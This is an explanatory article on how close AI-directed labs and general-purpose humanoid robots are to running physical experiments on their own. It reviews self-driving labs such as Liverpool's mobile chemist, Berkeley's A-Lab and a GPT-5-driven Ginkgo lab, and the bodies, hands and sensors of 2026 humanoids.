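# How close general-purpose humanoid robots are to running their own physical experiments

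## What it takes to run a physical experiment

A humanoid robot is roughly human in size and layout, with two arms and usually two legs. Automated laboratories already run thousands of experiments without humanoids, and in self-driving laboratories software even chooses the next experiment from earlier results, but each laboratory carries out only the procedures its builders prepared it for. A general-purpose humanoid controlled by a capable AI model could in principle use any bench, instrument or field site that people use. Such a robot is a form of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a body. How close it is to running experiments alone depends on everything an experiment involves, of which pipetting is a small part.

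In a typical experiment, a biologist might test which of twelve growth conditions best suits a cell culture, such as three doses of a growth factor, each given for one, two, four or six days. Finding the answer involves five jobs.

1. Design: choosing the experiment and the conditions to test.
2. Translation: turning the design into steps for the equipment at hand.
3. Handling: carrying out the steps.
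4. Checking: measuring, noticing failure and recovering from it.
5. Upkeep: supplying, cleaning and maintaining everything involved.

### The five jobs in a cell culture

Designing an experiment doesn't require a body, but it is hard because twelve conditions are a tiny sample of what the biologist could have tried. *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* (Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for better ways to turn human stem cells into the pigmented cells that line the back of the eye. The team varied seven parameters, from the dose of an inhibitor to the force of the pipetting, which gave some 200 million combinations. Each round took 40 to 45 days and had room for 48 wells, so they used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts a score for each untried combination along with the uncertainty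 of that prediction, and picks the next batch from combinations that look promising or whose predicted scores are very uncertain. After 143 conditions and 111 days, the team had cultures that scored 88% better than the unoptimised ones. *Accelerating cell culture media development using Bayesian optimization-based iterative experimental design* (Narayanan, Hinckley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to finding media that keep human immune cells alive. People still did much of the design in the stem-cell work. They chose the parameters, the ranges and the score, which was the share of each well that turned brown, and they warned that it did not capture the whole quality of the cells.

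The design then has to become a protocol, meaning the written steps, quantities and tolerances of an experiment. A biologist can describe one step as "change the medium." A worked example in *BioMARS* (2025), which describes a robotic system for biology, spells it out: fetch the container from the incubator, draw off 10 ml of old medium, add 10 ml of salt solution at 37 °C, shake for ten seconds, draw that off, add 10 ml of fresh medium at 37 °C, shake again, and return the container to 37 °C and 5% carbon dioxide. Under the marking scheme, this answer earns five points, and a version without the quantities loses one.

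The equipment also imposes limits. The robot in the stem-cell study could not set a pipette to an arbitrary volume, so it had nine pipettes with preset volumes and made up 260 µl from one stroke of 200 µl and two of 30 µl. *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* (Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues, 2025) lists what a user must do before an automatic pipetting machine will add 2 ml of medium to every well of a plate: check that the machine is free, book it, prepare tubes of medium, place the tubes and plate on the deck, and write a program that matches their positions. The appendix to the preprint version follows a longer order that uses four media in succession, with details such as the 186 ml needed of the second, though staff still take the samples.

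The most familiar part of running an experiment is handling the materials. The routine behind *RoboCulture* (2025), a robotic platform for biology, is typical: seed cells into a plate, put it on a shaker, carry it to a microscope or plate reader from time to time, judge how crowded the wells are, and split a full well into fresh ones. A person still did the seeding. Cells respond to how these steps are done, including the force of a pipette stroke, the vibration of the plate and the time it spends outside the incubator, so the steps are harder than they look. When Kanda and colleagues copied the manual protocol onto their robot, it completed all 48 wells without an operating error, but the yield was too low. They suspected the cause was human movements that nobody had written down. In the same trial, wells that sat at room temperature for 23 minutes in trypsin, the enzyme that loosens cells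 from the plate, scored a quarter lower than those that sat for 14.

A robot has to check its work throughout an experiment. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, distinguishes the feedback loop that uses measurements to choose the next experiment from the one that uses the result of each operation to choose the next operation. Suppose a robot must load a balance to 200 g. It should add 50 g if the balance reads 150 g, but only 20 g if it reads 180 g. If its last weight missed the pan, the reading has not changed and the robot still needs to add the same amount. A robot can also move smoothly but handle the wrong object, such as the tube next to the one it was sent to fetch. In the first weighing trials, some learned policies (a policy is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement) transferred the wrong weight quite smoothly, while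 a system built on a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials and completed eight of them. Checking is even harder in cell culture, because a mistake may only become visible days or weeks later.

Upkeep gets the least attention. Ochiai and colleagues use the word "care" for the work people do around automated experiments: restocking, cleaning, watching the machines and handling errors, along with the translation described above. They argue that the lack of automation for this work is a major barrier to a fully automatic laboratory. Three of them are inventors on patents covering their proposed remedy, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but other groups' descriptions of their own systems are consistent with it. For example, the robotic platform in *Closing the loop* tuned bacterial cultures over repeated rounds without supervision, but a person had to load the supplies first.

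An intervention is any moment when a person must help, correct or restart a robot. Counting interventions is one of the more reliable ways to judge a claim of independence, provided the count includes help with loading and cleaning. RoboVQA, an earlier benchmark that *Labference* draws on, distinguishes cognitive interventions, where a person corrects the plan, from physical ones, where a person helps with the movement.

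### Four kinds of body

Handling needs some kind of body, as do parts of checking and upkeep. The simplest is fixed automation, in which stationary machines move liquids or plates along set paths. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) describes RoboChem, a chemistry platform that consists of a liquid handler, syringe pumps, a reactor lit from outside and a spectrometer, with no arm. It optimises reactions very well but cannot rearrange itself for a different task.

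A robot arm adds reach. Most laboratory arms have six or seven degrees of freedom (independent ways a joint or body can move), and most end in a simple two-jawed gripper instead of a hand. The enzyme platform in *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* uses a common arrangement, in which an arm with six degrees of freedom and 3D-printed fingers carries plates between a pipetting station and a plate reader. An arm on a wheeled base, called a mobile manipulator, can serve instruments across a room.

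Humanoids are harder to define. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) defines them by purpose, as robots that use human-scale doors, stairs, furniture and tools and give signals people can read. Its classes include an upper body on a fixed mount, a torso on wheels and a full legged machine. Laboratory papers also use the word loosely. Kanda and colleagues call their robot, the Maholo LabDroid, a versatile humanoid, though it is a pair of arms at a workbench.

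### The argument over human shape

One argument for giving robots a human shape is that people built laboratories for themselves. Benches are at waist height, and caps, knobs and pipettes fit fingers. Similarly, in surgery, existing robots such as the da Vinci need specially made instruments, whereas a humanoid might be able to use the surgeon's own, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026). The study leaves open whether today's humanoids are precise, stable and safe enough for surgery.

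*Humanoid World Models* (2025) argues that training demonstrations are also easier to collect for humanoids, because a body like ours can copy human motions directly. Researchers at Argonne, a US national laboratory, plan to fit scientists with sensors, record them at the bench and train robots on the recordings, but not necessarily humanoid ones. According to Argonne's *Argonne researchers to develop learning-based robots as step toward a scientific assistant*, the project will sort laboratory tasks by difficulty and precision and match each to a fixed, humanoid or hybrid robot.

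Engineers on the other side of the debate would choose a robot's design to suit its task. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the Korean institute KAIST, told Popular Science that wheels can be the efficient choice for fast movement and that a design should fit the working environment and the job. *X2-N* (2026) notes that legs handle rough terrain well, but that each footfall uses energy and complicates the motion. *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes wheeled half-humanoids as simpler than robots with feet, but less nimble and with a larger footprint. Having fewer joints also means fewer parts to buy and fewer that can break, and a base that cannot fall over keeps the robot steadier for tasks such as pouring acid.

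Equipment designed for humans may not require a robot with a human body. UK Catalysis Hub's *Data-driven discovery in supramolecular chemistry* describes mobile robots that share a mass spectrometer and a magnetic resonance spectrometer with human chemists, without extensive redesign of the laboratory. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia expect the equipment to change too, citing a crystallisation instrument whose makers simplified its interface so that a robot could insert vials. They reject the goal of making humanoids imitate human scientists.

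Legs add little in most laboratories because the floors are flat, though they help on stairs and at field sites. Hands are useful at almost every bench, but they are harder to build. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023) described a gripper with the dexterity of a human hand as still quite far off, and most laboratories at the time used 3D-printed fingers or exchangeable tools. Such fittings are practical in a laboratory that runs one assay all year, and a fixed arm will probably outperform a humanoid there for a long time. A humanoid would be most useful in a laboratory whose protocol changes every week, where nobody has time to build a fixture for each new vessel.

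### What "autonomous" can mean

A robot of any shape may be moving for one of three quite different reasons, and a short video seldom reveals which.

A person may be controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Surgeons use the da Vinci this way. When a teleoperated robot uncaps a tube, we learn something about its hands and motors but nothing about its AI. Teleoperation is still useful for producing training examples. Ochiai and colleagues cite work in which robots learned precise tasks from about 50 human demonstrations, or ten minutes of them, with success rates of 80 to 90%.

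The robot may instead be repeating a programmed procedure. In the usual method, called teaching and playback, an engineer stores a series of positions and the arm repeats them on command. The stem-cell system worked largely this way, with separate stored programs for seeding, changing the medium and moving the cells to new plates, but its software chose the conditions for each round. Because one experiment can combine autonomous design with programmed handling, it makes little sense to ask whether a laboratory is autonomous without specifying the task.

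The strongest claim is that the robot decides and adapts as it goes. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a two-armed robot, working among conventional instruments, ran 15 rounds of an experiment on removing dye from wastewater. AI agents planned each round, an optimiser proposed the settings, and the robot's learned movements still worked when the instruments were in different places. The share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%. Dye concentration is proportional to −log₁₀ of that share, which fell from 0.086 to 0.0013, so the best treatment left 98.5% less dye than the starting one. The paper reports that nobody intervened. This is a real closed loop, but it covers only one chemical process in one laboratory.

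Adapting is also a weaker achievement than zero-shot performance, which means succeeding without training or examples for that particular task or place. A robot that practised for a month on one centrifuge may cope well when somebody moves the centrifuge along the bench, but fail completely with the lid on another manufacturer's model.

### The ADePT scale

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, of Loughborough University, proposed grading these differences with a framework called ADePT, which stands for adaptability and learning, dexterity, perception, and task complexity. They scored published laboratory robots on each dimension against a written rubric.

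| Dimension | What counts | A case from their review |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability and learning | Learning from experience, adjusting in mid-task, carrying skills over to new tasks | A robot trained partly in simulation weighs unfamiliar powders to the milligram |
| Dexterity | Degrees of freedom, force and touch sensing, range of objects the gripper can hold | An arm seats a well plate to within a fraction of a millimetre by touch |
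| Perception | Variety of sensors, use of their readings during movement, awareness of the surroundings | A vision system locates transparent glassware |
| Task complexity | Number of steps, planning, tolerance of uncertainty, variety of tasks | Several robots complete a 12-step X-ray diffraction procedure |

By one assessment, most laboratory robots still mainly carry materials between instruments. They are precise and reliable when following a script, but have limited adaptability and perception. Recent systems score higher, but even those that complete long procedures usually need a person to change the task logic or recover from a failure.

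However, ADePT grades only the robot, while separate planning software usually designs the experiment. None of ADePT's four dimensions covers restocking or cleaning. A dexterous, perceptive robot could also score highly and still drop one tube in fifty. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia therefore ask research groups to publish, alongside the scores, error rates for each step, the variation between runs, and a record of what failed and whether the robot recovered.

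## Automated laboratories that already run experiments

Self-driving laboratories differ widely in their hardware but repeat the same cycle. Software fits a model to the results so far and applies a rule to pick the next experiment. Machines run it, instruments measure the outcome, and the software adds the measurement to its data and refits the model. Engineers call this a closed loop because nobody has to step in between rounds.

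### How software picks the next experiment

In Bayesian optimisation, the method behind the stem-cell search that Kanda and colleagues ran, the model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. For any untried recipe *x* it supplies a predicted result, *μ*(*x*), and a standard deviation, *σ*(*x*), which is small near recipes that the laboratory has tested and large far away from them. An acquisition function then combines the two into a single score. One common choice is the upper confidence bound:

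*a*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*)

The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score. The constant *κ* sets how much uncertainty counts toward that score. When *κ* is zero, the software always chooses the recipe with the best predicted result, while a large *κ* makes it choose recipes whose results are most uncertain.

Suppose a chemist wants a catalyst that produces as much hydrogen as possible. The best one so far gives 10 units, three untested recipes remain, and *κ* is 1.

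| Recipe | Prediction *μ* | Uncertainty *σ* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 12 |

A has the best prediction, but the robot makes B first because B could easily turn out much better than its predicted 9, which gives it the highest score. Suppose B gives 13 units. C has similar ingredients, and its correlation with B in the model is 0.8. B and C started out equally uncertain, so if the measurement is exact, the prediction for C rises by 0.8 × (13 − 9), to 11.2. Its uncertainty is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, and falls to 2.4. C now scores 13.6, while A, which has nothing in common with B, still scores 12.5, so the robot makes C next. If B had given only 7 units, C's score would have fallen to 8.8 and the robot would have made A next. With *κ* at zero, the robot would have started with A and might never have tried B or C.

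Real laboratories usually pick experiments in batches, since most of their equipment can process many samples at once. Two weaknesses of the method are that it searches only the variables somebody has listed and that it treats the instrument's readings as correct.

### Robots that search with statistics

In 2020, a mobile manipulator at the University of Liverpool ran this kind of loop for eight days, looking for mixtures that use light to make hydrogen from water. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) reports 688 experiments over ten variables. The university's press release, in Lab Manager's *Would This Robot Scientist Be a Fit in Your Lab?*, puts the number of possible mixtures at more than 98 million, so the robot tested about one in 140,000. The best mixture it found was six times as active as the ones it started from.

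The robot weighed the solids, dispensed the liquids, removed air from the vessels, ran the reaction and measured the products. It worked for 172 of the 192 hours, stopping only to recharge, and travelled 2.17 km. The researchers chose the ten variables and programmed every movement, but gave the robot no guidance once the search began. Benjamin Burger, the doctoral student who built the system, said the biggest challenge was making it robust. The run involved 6,500 manipulations, so even an error rate of one in a thousand would have meant six or seven failures.

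Andrew Cooper, who led the project, wanted to avoid the usual approach of permanently wiring instruments together. He told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to such a system is expensive and can take a year. His robot is 1.75 metres tall and can reach about as far as a person, so it could use instruments in a standard laboratory. People now make a similar argument for humanoids, although this robot had neither legs nor human-like hands. It found its position by laser scanning and touch instead of vision, so it could work in complete darkness. A robot like this presumably needs everything to stay roughly where its programmers expect it.

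The second weakness, trust in the instrument, caused trouble for the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make inorganic powders. The software plans each synthesis from computed stability data, published recipes and its own earlier results. The robots mix and bake the ingredients, and an X-ray diffractometer examines the product. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented the first results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In the original abstract, which the literature index QxMD reproduces, they claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

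Outside researchers questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the X-ray data proved that the A-Lab had made them. Diffraction identifies a crystal by the angles at which it scatters X-rays. Two related crystals can scatter them in almost the same way, and a baked powder is often a mixture, so software can find a good match for a compound that isn't there. In a closed loop, this kind of error can spread because the system records a false success as a real one and uses it to choose later experiments.

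In an *Author Correction* (2026), issued more than two years after publication, Szymanski and colleagues write that they used "novel" to mean new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound that had been in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

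Most of the syntheses therefore remain valid, and making 36 compounds in 17 days is still fast, although the claim of discovery was wrong as most readers would have understood it. The robots handled the materials well, but people had to determine what the robots had made.

The A-Lab is still running. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes it making materials through the night, including battery materials whose conductivity it also measures. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction of the research. According to the magazine, the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from home and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras.

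### Language models in the loop

A language model is trained on much of the published literature, so it might make better first guesses than a Gaussian process, which starts with no chemical knowledge. It might also suggest ingredients that nobody had put on the list. An early test was Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described in 2023. It used GPT-4 to look up procedures and write code for a liquid-handling robot, which then ran some well-known coupling reactions.

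Smith, Wong and colleagues have since applied the same idea on a far larger scale. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, they connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells. The laboratory is made up of carts, each holding one instrument and a robot arm, and a track that carries plates between them.

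GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, fitting 78 recipes on each and repeating every recipe four times. A validation program rejected any design that the equipment could not carry out, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed. Other software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the carts, which dispensed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly a fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next plates.

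The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project covered about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Its yield was also 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre.

Those headline figures come from reactions that people ran by hand in 2 ml tubes. In the tiny wells that the robots used, the same recipe gave 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the previous record-holder's 0.25 or so. Another of GPT-5's recipes reached 0.72 in the wells, though its results varied a lot between repeats. In the tubes, it cost only slightly more per gram than the first recipe.

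It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then the team had improved the DNA template and the cell extract, given the model internet access and analysis software, and shown it the paper that held the previous record. The team reports no comparison with a conventional optimiser working on the same plates. But before GPT-5 saw that paper, it had already suggested several of the ingredients behind the earlier record. It also made few serious mistakes. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates, one of which contained only glucose and ribose because of a unit conversion error.

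Ginkgo's staff prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded supplies, monitored the system remotely, and wrote all the protocols that ran the carts. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged that results for the same recipe varied by more than 40% on some plates. People tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some and reformulated others, and the typical variation then fell to 17%. They also bought many of the extra ingredients on GPT-5's request list, but could not find a commercial source for most of the enzymes on it.

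OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the work needed human oversight and that the results cover one protein in one system. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard gel test. All its authors are current or former employees of OpenAI or Ginkgo Bioworks, which funded the study, and Ginkgo announced it as a preprint not yet peer reviewed.

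A system at Hong Kong Polytechnic University makes complete devices. *Agentic Robotic Boxes for Perovskite Solar Cell Fabrication with Recipe Language Model* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 connected boxes that made and tested 50,764 solar cells. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light well in thin films, but moisture and oxygen can disrupt fabrication. Seven of the boxes therefore keep air out while robots mix solutions and spin them into films. Another three add layers in a vacuum, and the last contains measuring instruments.

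The team further trained an open general-purpose language model on recipes from more than 60,000 published studies, then on results from the boxes. The model recommends a recipe, and a digital twin, a simulation kept in sync with the real equipment, converts it into commands.

| Stage | Cells made | Recipe variables | Main addition | Best efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7,680 | 15 | Basic perovskite film | 17.4% |
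| II | 25,280 | 46 | Additives and a molecular layer | About 23% |
| III | 9,460 | 88 | Surface treatments | 25.6% |
| IV | 8,344 | 88 | Separately tuned molecular layers | 27.0% |

The best cell has a certified efficiency of 26.5%, meaning that it turns that share of the incoming light's energy into electricity. This figure, which the team compares to the record efficiencies of expert researchers, is strong evidence of skilled fabrication. Evidence for the language model's own contribution is weaker. Each large improvement came as the system gained new variables and new kinds of layer, and many of these were techniques that solar-cell researchers already used. The model scored about 80% for recommending recipes and explaining results, but the team wrote the scoring criteria itself.

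The boxes did all the routine handling and measuring, including moving samples and consumables between boxes. The main text does not report who refilled, cleaned or repaired them, or how long the 50,764 cells took. The system had more than 1,500 components, so its upkeep could have been a lot of work.

### Who does the remaining work

The Institute of Science Tokyo wants machines to do nearly all of this work. In April 2026 it opened a laboratory with ten robots, including the Maholo LabDroid, the two-armed bench robot from the stem-cell study. Bernama's *Tokyo Unmanned Lab Opens With Robots At Work* (2026) reports that the facility has no human staff. The robots carry out medical experiments that researchers used to do. According to Tech Briefs, Maholo can transfer reagents, operate temperature-controlled equipment and culture cells, and an extra joint in its upper arm helps it work in confined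 spaces. A hospital in Kobe has used it to culture stem cells for clinical research.

The term "unmanned" fits the room, but people at the university's Robotics Innovation Center manage and operate the robots. So far, the evidence from Tokyo covers only the handling work. The university hopes to have about 2,000 robots by 2040, which would do nearly everything from forming a hypothesis to testing it. The accounts of the opening describe no completed experiment that would show how far along this plan is.

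The other four laboratories have published enough detail to compare who did each job.

| Laboratory | Design | Translation | Handling | Checking | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | Software, within ten variables | People programmed the steps | Robot | Robot measured the products | Robot recharged itself |
| A-Lab | Software, in a direction people set | Software, for powder synthesis | Robots | Software, though people had to re-examine its conclusions | People deal with many of the stoppages |
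| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | GPT-5, towards a goal people set | Software, using protocols people wrote | Carts; people for the tubes | Carts measured; people traced and fixed faults | People |
| Hong Kong | Language model, within set variables | Software | Robots | Robots measured | Not described |

AI already directs physical experiments without humanoids. The design column in particular is further along than many people might expect. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, nevertheless thinks design is the real limit. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize depend on intelligence and that running more experiments won't produce them. His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in this view, but it is a fair point about systems that mostly improve known recipes. Better ideas don't help much with the practical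 problem, though, because a self-driving laboratory can't test even a brilliant idea if the test requires a procedure it can't perform.

All of these systems are limited most by the range of procedures they can run. In the Ginkgo study, this limit was partly a choice, because Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing protocols so that it would work on biology instead of debugging the equipment. Other groups are now testing AI agents that set up and operate instruments themselves. Better software could also make fuller use of the carts, which can connect over 100 pieces of equipment. At a demonstration in February 2026, visitors watched the carts run dozens of experiments at once, after some conference-goers had typed in suggestions earlier that day.

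Even so, the carts are built around plates of a standard size. The cell extract in all of GPT-5's reactions came from bacteria that Ginkgo's staff grew in five-litre vessels, washed three times, froze in liquid nitrogen, thawed and broke open in a homogeniser. These steps can't be done in a 384-well plate. Engineers could automate them with another purpose-built machine, but a research laboratory has hundreds of such chores, and many come up too rarely to justify one. Even tiny chores can need special hardware. In the A-Lab's early days, Gerbrand Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one piece of equipment so that the robots could start it.

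## The humanoid robots of 2026 and their limits

A humanoid with good fingers could press the A-Lab's start button without any special fitting. Whether today's humanoids could do the many other chores in a research laboratory depends first on their bodies, which their makers designed for other work. Figure, an American start-up, wants to put its robots in homes. Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics intend theirs for factories and warehouses. The Chinese company Unitree sells cheaper machines, including versions that researchers can program, and a state-backed centre in Beijing makes Tien Kung 3.0.

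Most entries in the table come from the robots' makers, who published them without independent tests, so these entries are best read as claims. Asterisks mark entries from other sources. 하 reported Figure's output in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, and Robozaps, a reseller, reported where this year's Atlas robots are going. The Digit entries come from Heymanoid, an unofficial catalogue, and Sacra, which profiles companies for investors. The two marked prices come from an MIT equipment page and RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Overview*.

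| Robot | Hands | Payload | Running time | Price | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | Five fingers, fingertip touch sensors, palm cameras | 20 kg | 5 h | No public price | Over 350 left the factory by April 2026* |
| Tesla Optimus | Five fingers, design still changing | No current figure | No current figure | Not on sale | Inside Tesla only; outside deliveries planned for late 2027 |
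| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Touch sensors in fingers and palm | 30 kg sustained, 20 kg in one hand | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | No public price | All 2026 units go to Hyundai and Google DeepMind* |
| Agility Digit | Mitt-like grippers* | 16 kg* | Up to 4 h | No public price | At work for customers; next version due December 2026 |
| Unitree G1 | None on the basic model; optional three-fingered hand | 2–3 kg per arm | 2 h | From $13,500; $60,000 quoted for a research version with hands* | On sale |
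| Unitree H2 Plus | Optional five-fingered hand with touch sensors | 7 kg per arm | 3 h | On request; the basic H2 from about $30,000* | Through Unitree's sales staff |
| Tien Kung 3.0 | No current figure | No current figure | No current figure | No public price | Launched February 2026 |

### Legs and balance

A walking robot stays upright by controlling where its weight and movement press on the floor. Engineers call this spot the zero-moment point, and the robot won't tip over while the point stays inside the area its feet cover. In the simplest model, it lies at

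*p* = *x* − (*h*/*g*)*a*

where *x* is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, *h* is its height, *a* is its forward acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is a metre up, accelerating forward at 1 m/s² moves the point back by 10 cm, which is most of the way to the heel. Carrying things has a similar effect. A 70 kg robot that holds a 5 kg bottle 70 cm in front of it shifts the combined centre of mass forward by almost 5 cm, so it has to lean back.

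Rodney Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* reports that most humanoids use a version of this method, probably combined with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). These robots have stiff legs and powerful motors instead of the springy tendons that store energy in human legs. When one stumbles, its motors use a lot of energy to keep it upright, and if it falls anyway, a fast-moving metal leg can injure someone. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

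Brooks points out that doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight and makes it fall twice as far, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy. Real designs differ less than this. A toppling Atlas, which weighs 90 kg and is 1.9 m tall, releases nearly four times as much energy as a toppling G1, which weighs 35 kg and is 1.32 m tall. A commenter from Agility replied to Brooks that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs and that motors can now imitate their effect.

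In a laboratory, a legged robot will find it harder to stand still enough to pipette than to walk, and it will fall over if it loses power. MIT's G1 came with a gantry to hang it from. Brooks expects many future humanoids to have wheels instead of feet and still be called humanoids. But legs do help with low cupboards and awkward corners. Tien Kung 3.0 can kneel, bend and turn in confined spaces, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026).

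### Arms

An arm needs six degrees of freedom to hold an object in any position and at any angle. A seventh lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still, which is useful inside a fume hood or a crowded incubator. The Unitree H2 has seven in each arm. The basic G1 has only five, so there are many angles at which it couldn't hold a pipette, but the research version can have two more in each wrist.

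Strength is rarely a problem. A full one-litre bottle weighs between one and two kilograms, which even Unitree's G1 should be able to lift, though the company warns that the maximum load varies greatly with the arm's posture.

Accuracy is a bigger concern. The H2's upper arm and forearm are 69 cm long together, so an error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder can move the end of the arm by 1.2 mm, and errors at other joints may add to it. In a standard 384-well plate, the centres of neighbouring wells are 4.5 mm apart, and a pipette tip that lands 2 mm off-centre will hit the rim. In 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guessed from videos that robots trained on human demonstrations were accurate to between one and three centimetres. Errors of that size would put the tip two to seven wells from its target.

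Holson's guess was about learned behaviour, and better control could improve on it with the same motors. One such method is visual servoing, in which a camera near the hand tracks the gap between tip and well while the arm keeps correcting. Buyers can't easily tell how well any of this works, because Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) lists a reach of 2.3 m for Atlas but no positioning accuracy, and Unitree lists none for the H2's arm.

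Pouring requires a robot to move its wrist smoothly more than precisely. The flow from a bottle depends on its tilt, the level of the liquid and the shape of the neck, so the robot has to slow down as it nears the target amount, preferably with a scale underneath to measure how much it has poured. A legged robot must do this while its ankles and hips make small corrections to stay upright.

### Hands

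Most robot arms use a two-jawed gripper, a design from the mid-1960s. One German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

Robot fingers are hard to build because a hand has little room for motors, gears, cables and sensors. Small gears also have small teeth, which must take the shock whenever a finger hits the bench. Tesla has largely settled the design of the rest of Optimus but is still working on the hands' custom gears, structure and durability, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). In September, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a report that the hands break.

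The Sharpa Wave, the optional hand for the H2 Plus, is the best documented in this group. Unitree lists 22 powered degrees of freedom, a grip force of 150 newtons, and fingertips that return to the same position within a millimetre. This repeatability figure doesn't include errors from the arm or from the camera's estimate of where a tube is. Unitree gives no working lifetime for the hand, which matters because a robot that opened 200 tubes a day would make the same twist 50,000 times in 250 working days.

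Cheaper hands are much simpler. The G1's optional hand has a thumb with three powered joints and two fingers with two each. That is probably enough to hold a tube, but it makes it hard to hold a pipette and press its plunger with the same hand.

Agility's engineers have shown the next version of Digit removing one pair of hands and attaching another in their laboratory (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). Changeable hands could suit research well because a robot could carry plates with a flat gripper and use delicate fingers for caps and tubing. Laboratories then wouldn't have to wait for one hand that can do everything.

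### Touch and cameras

A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force, so a person twisting a stiff cap can feel its resistance through the whole arm.

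Robots have begun to catch up on some of these measures. Each fingertip of the Figure 03 can detect a force of about 0.03 newtons, the weight of three grams. Figure built its own sensors because it found that those on the market couldn't withstand real use. Unitree claims that the Sharpa hand can detect 0.005 newtons, the weight of half a gram, and has more than 1,000 sensing points per fingertip. That matches the human count, but most of these points presumably measure the same thing, and covering the rest of the hand would take many more.

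Touch would help a robot notice whether a pipette tip is firmly on, whether a cap is cross-threaded, and whether a wet tube is slipping out of its grip. Cameras often miss these things because the robot's own fingers block the view.

Head cameras have other weaknesses. The H2 can estimate distance by comparing the views from two cameras in its head, but they focus only on objects at least 40 cm away, so the fine marks on a tube held closer would be blurred. Many robots, including the G1, also carry a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. These cameras often fail on clear glass and clear liquids, both common in chemistry laboratories, because light passes through or bounces off at odd angles. Close-up cameras help with the focus problem. The Figure 03 has one in each palm, and the H2 Plus can have one on each wrist.

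### Brooks's argument about dexterity

Brooks published his essay in September 2025, after Tesla and Figure both announced plans to train robots on videos of people using their hands. He wrote that expecting humanoids trained this way to replace manual workers within decades was "pure fantasy thinking."

His evidence starts with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and needed four times as long, although she could still see everything and feel the rest of her hand. A video of the first attempt would show her movements but not the sensations that guided them.

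Brooks argues that the successes of machine learning, which people often cite as a reason to simply collect more data, all relied on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. In speech recognition, software first splits the sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what listeners need. Image recognition preserves the layout of the picture and looks for the same patterns everywhere in it, an idea borrowed from research on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Touch has no equivalent, because nobody has developed a general way to record it, store it and play it back.

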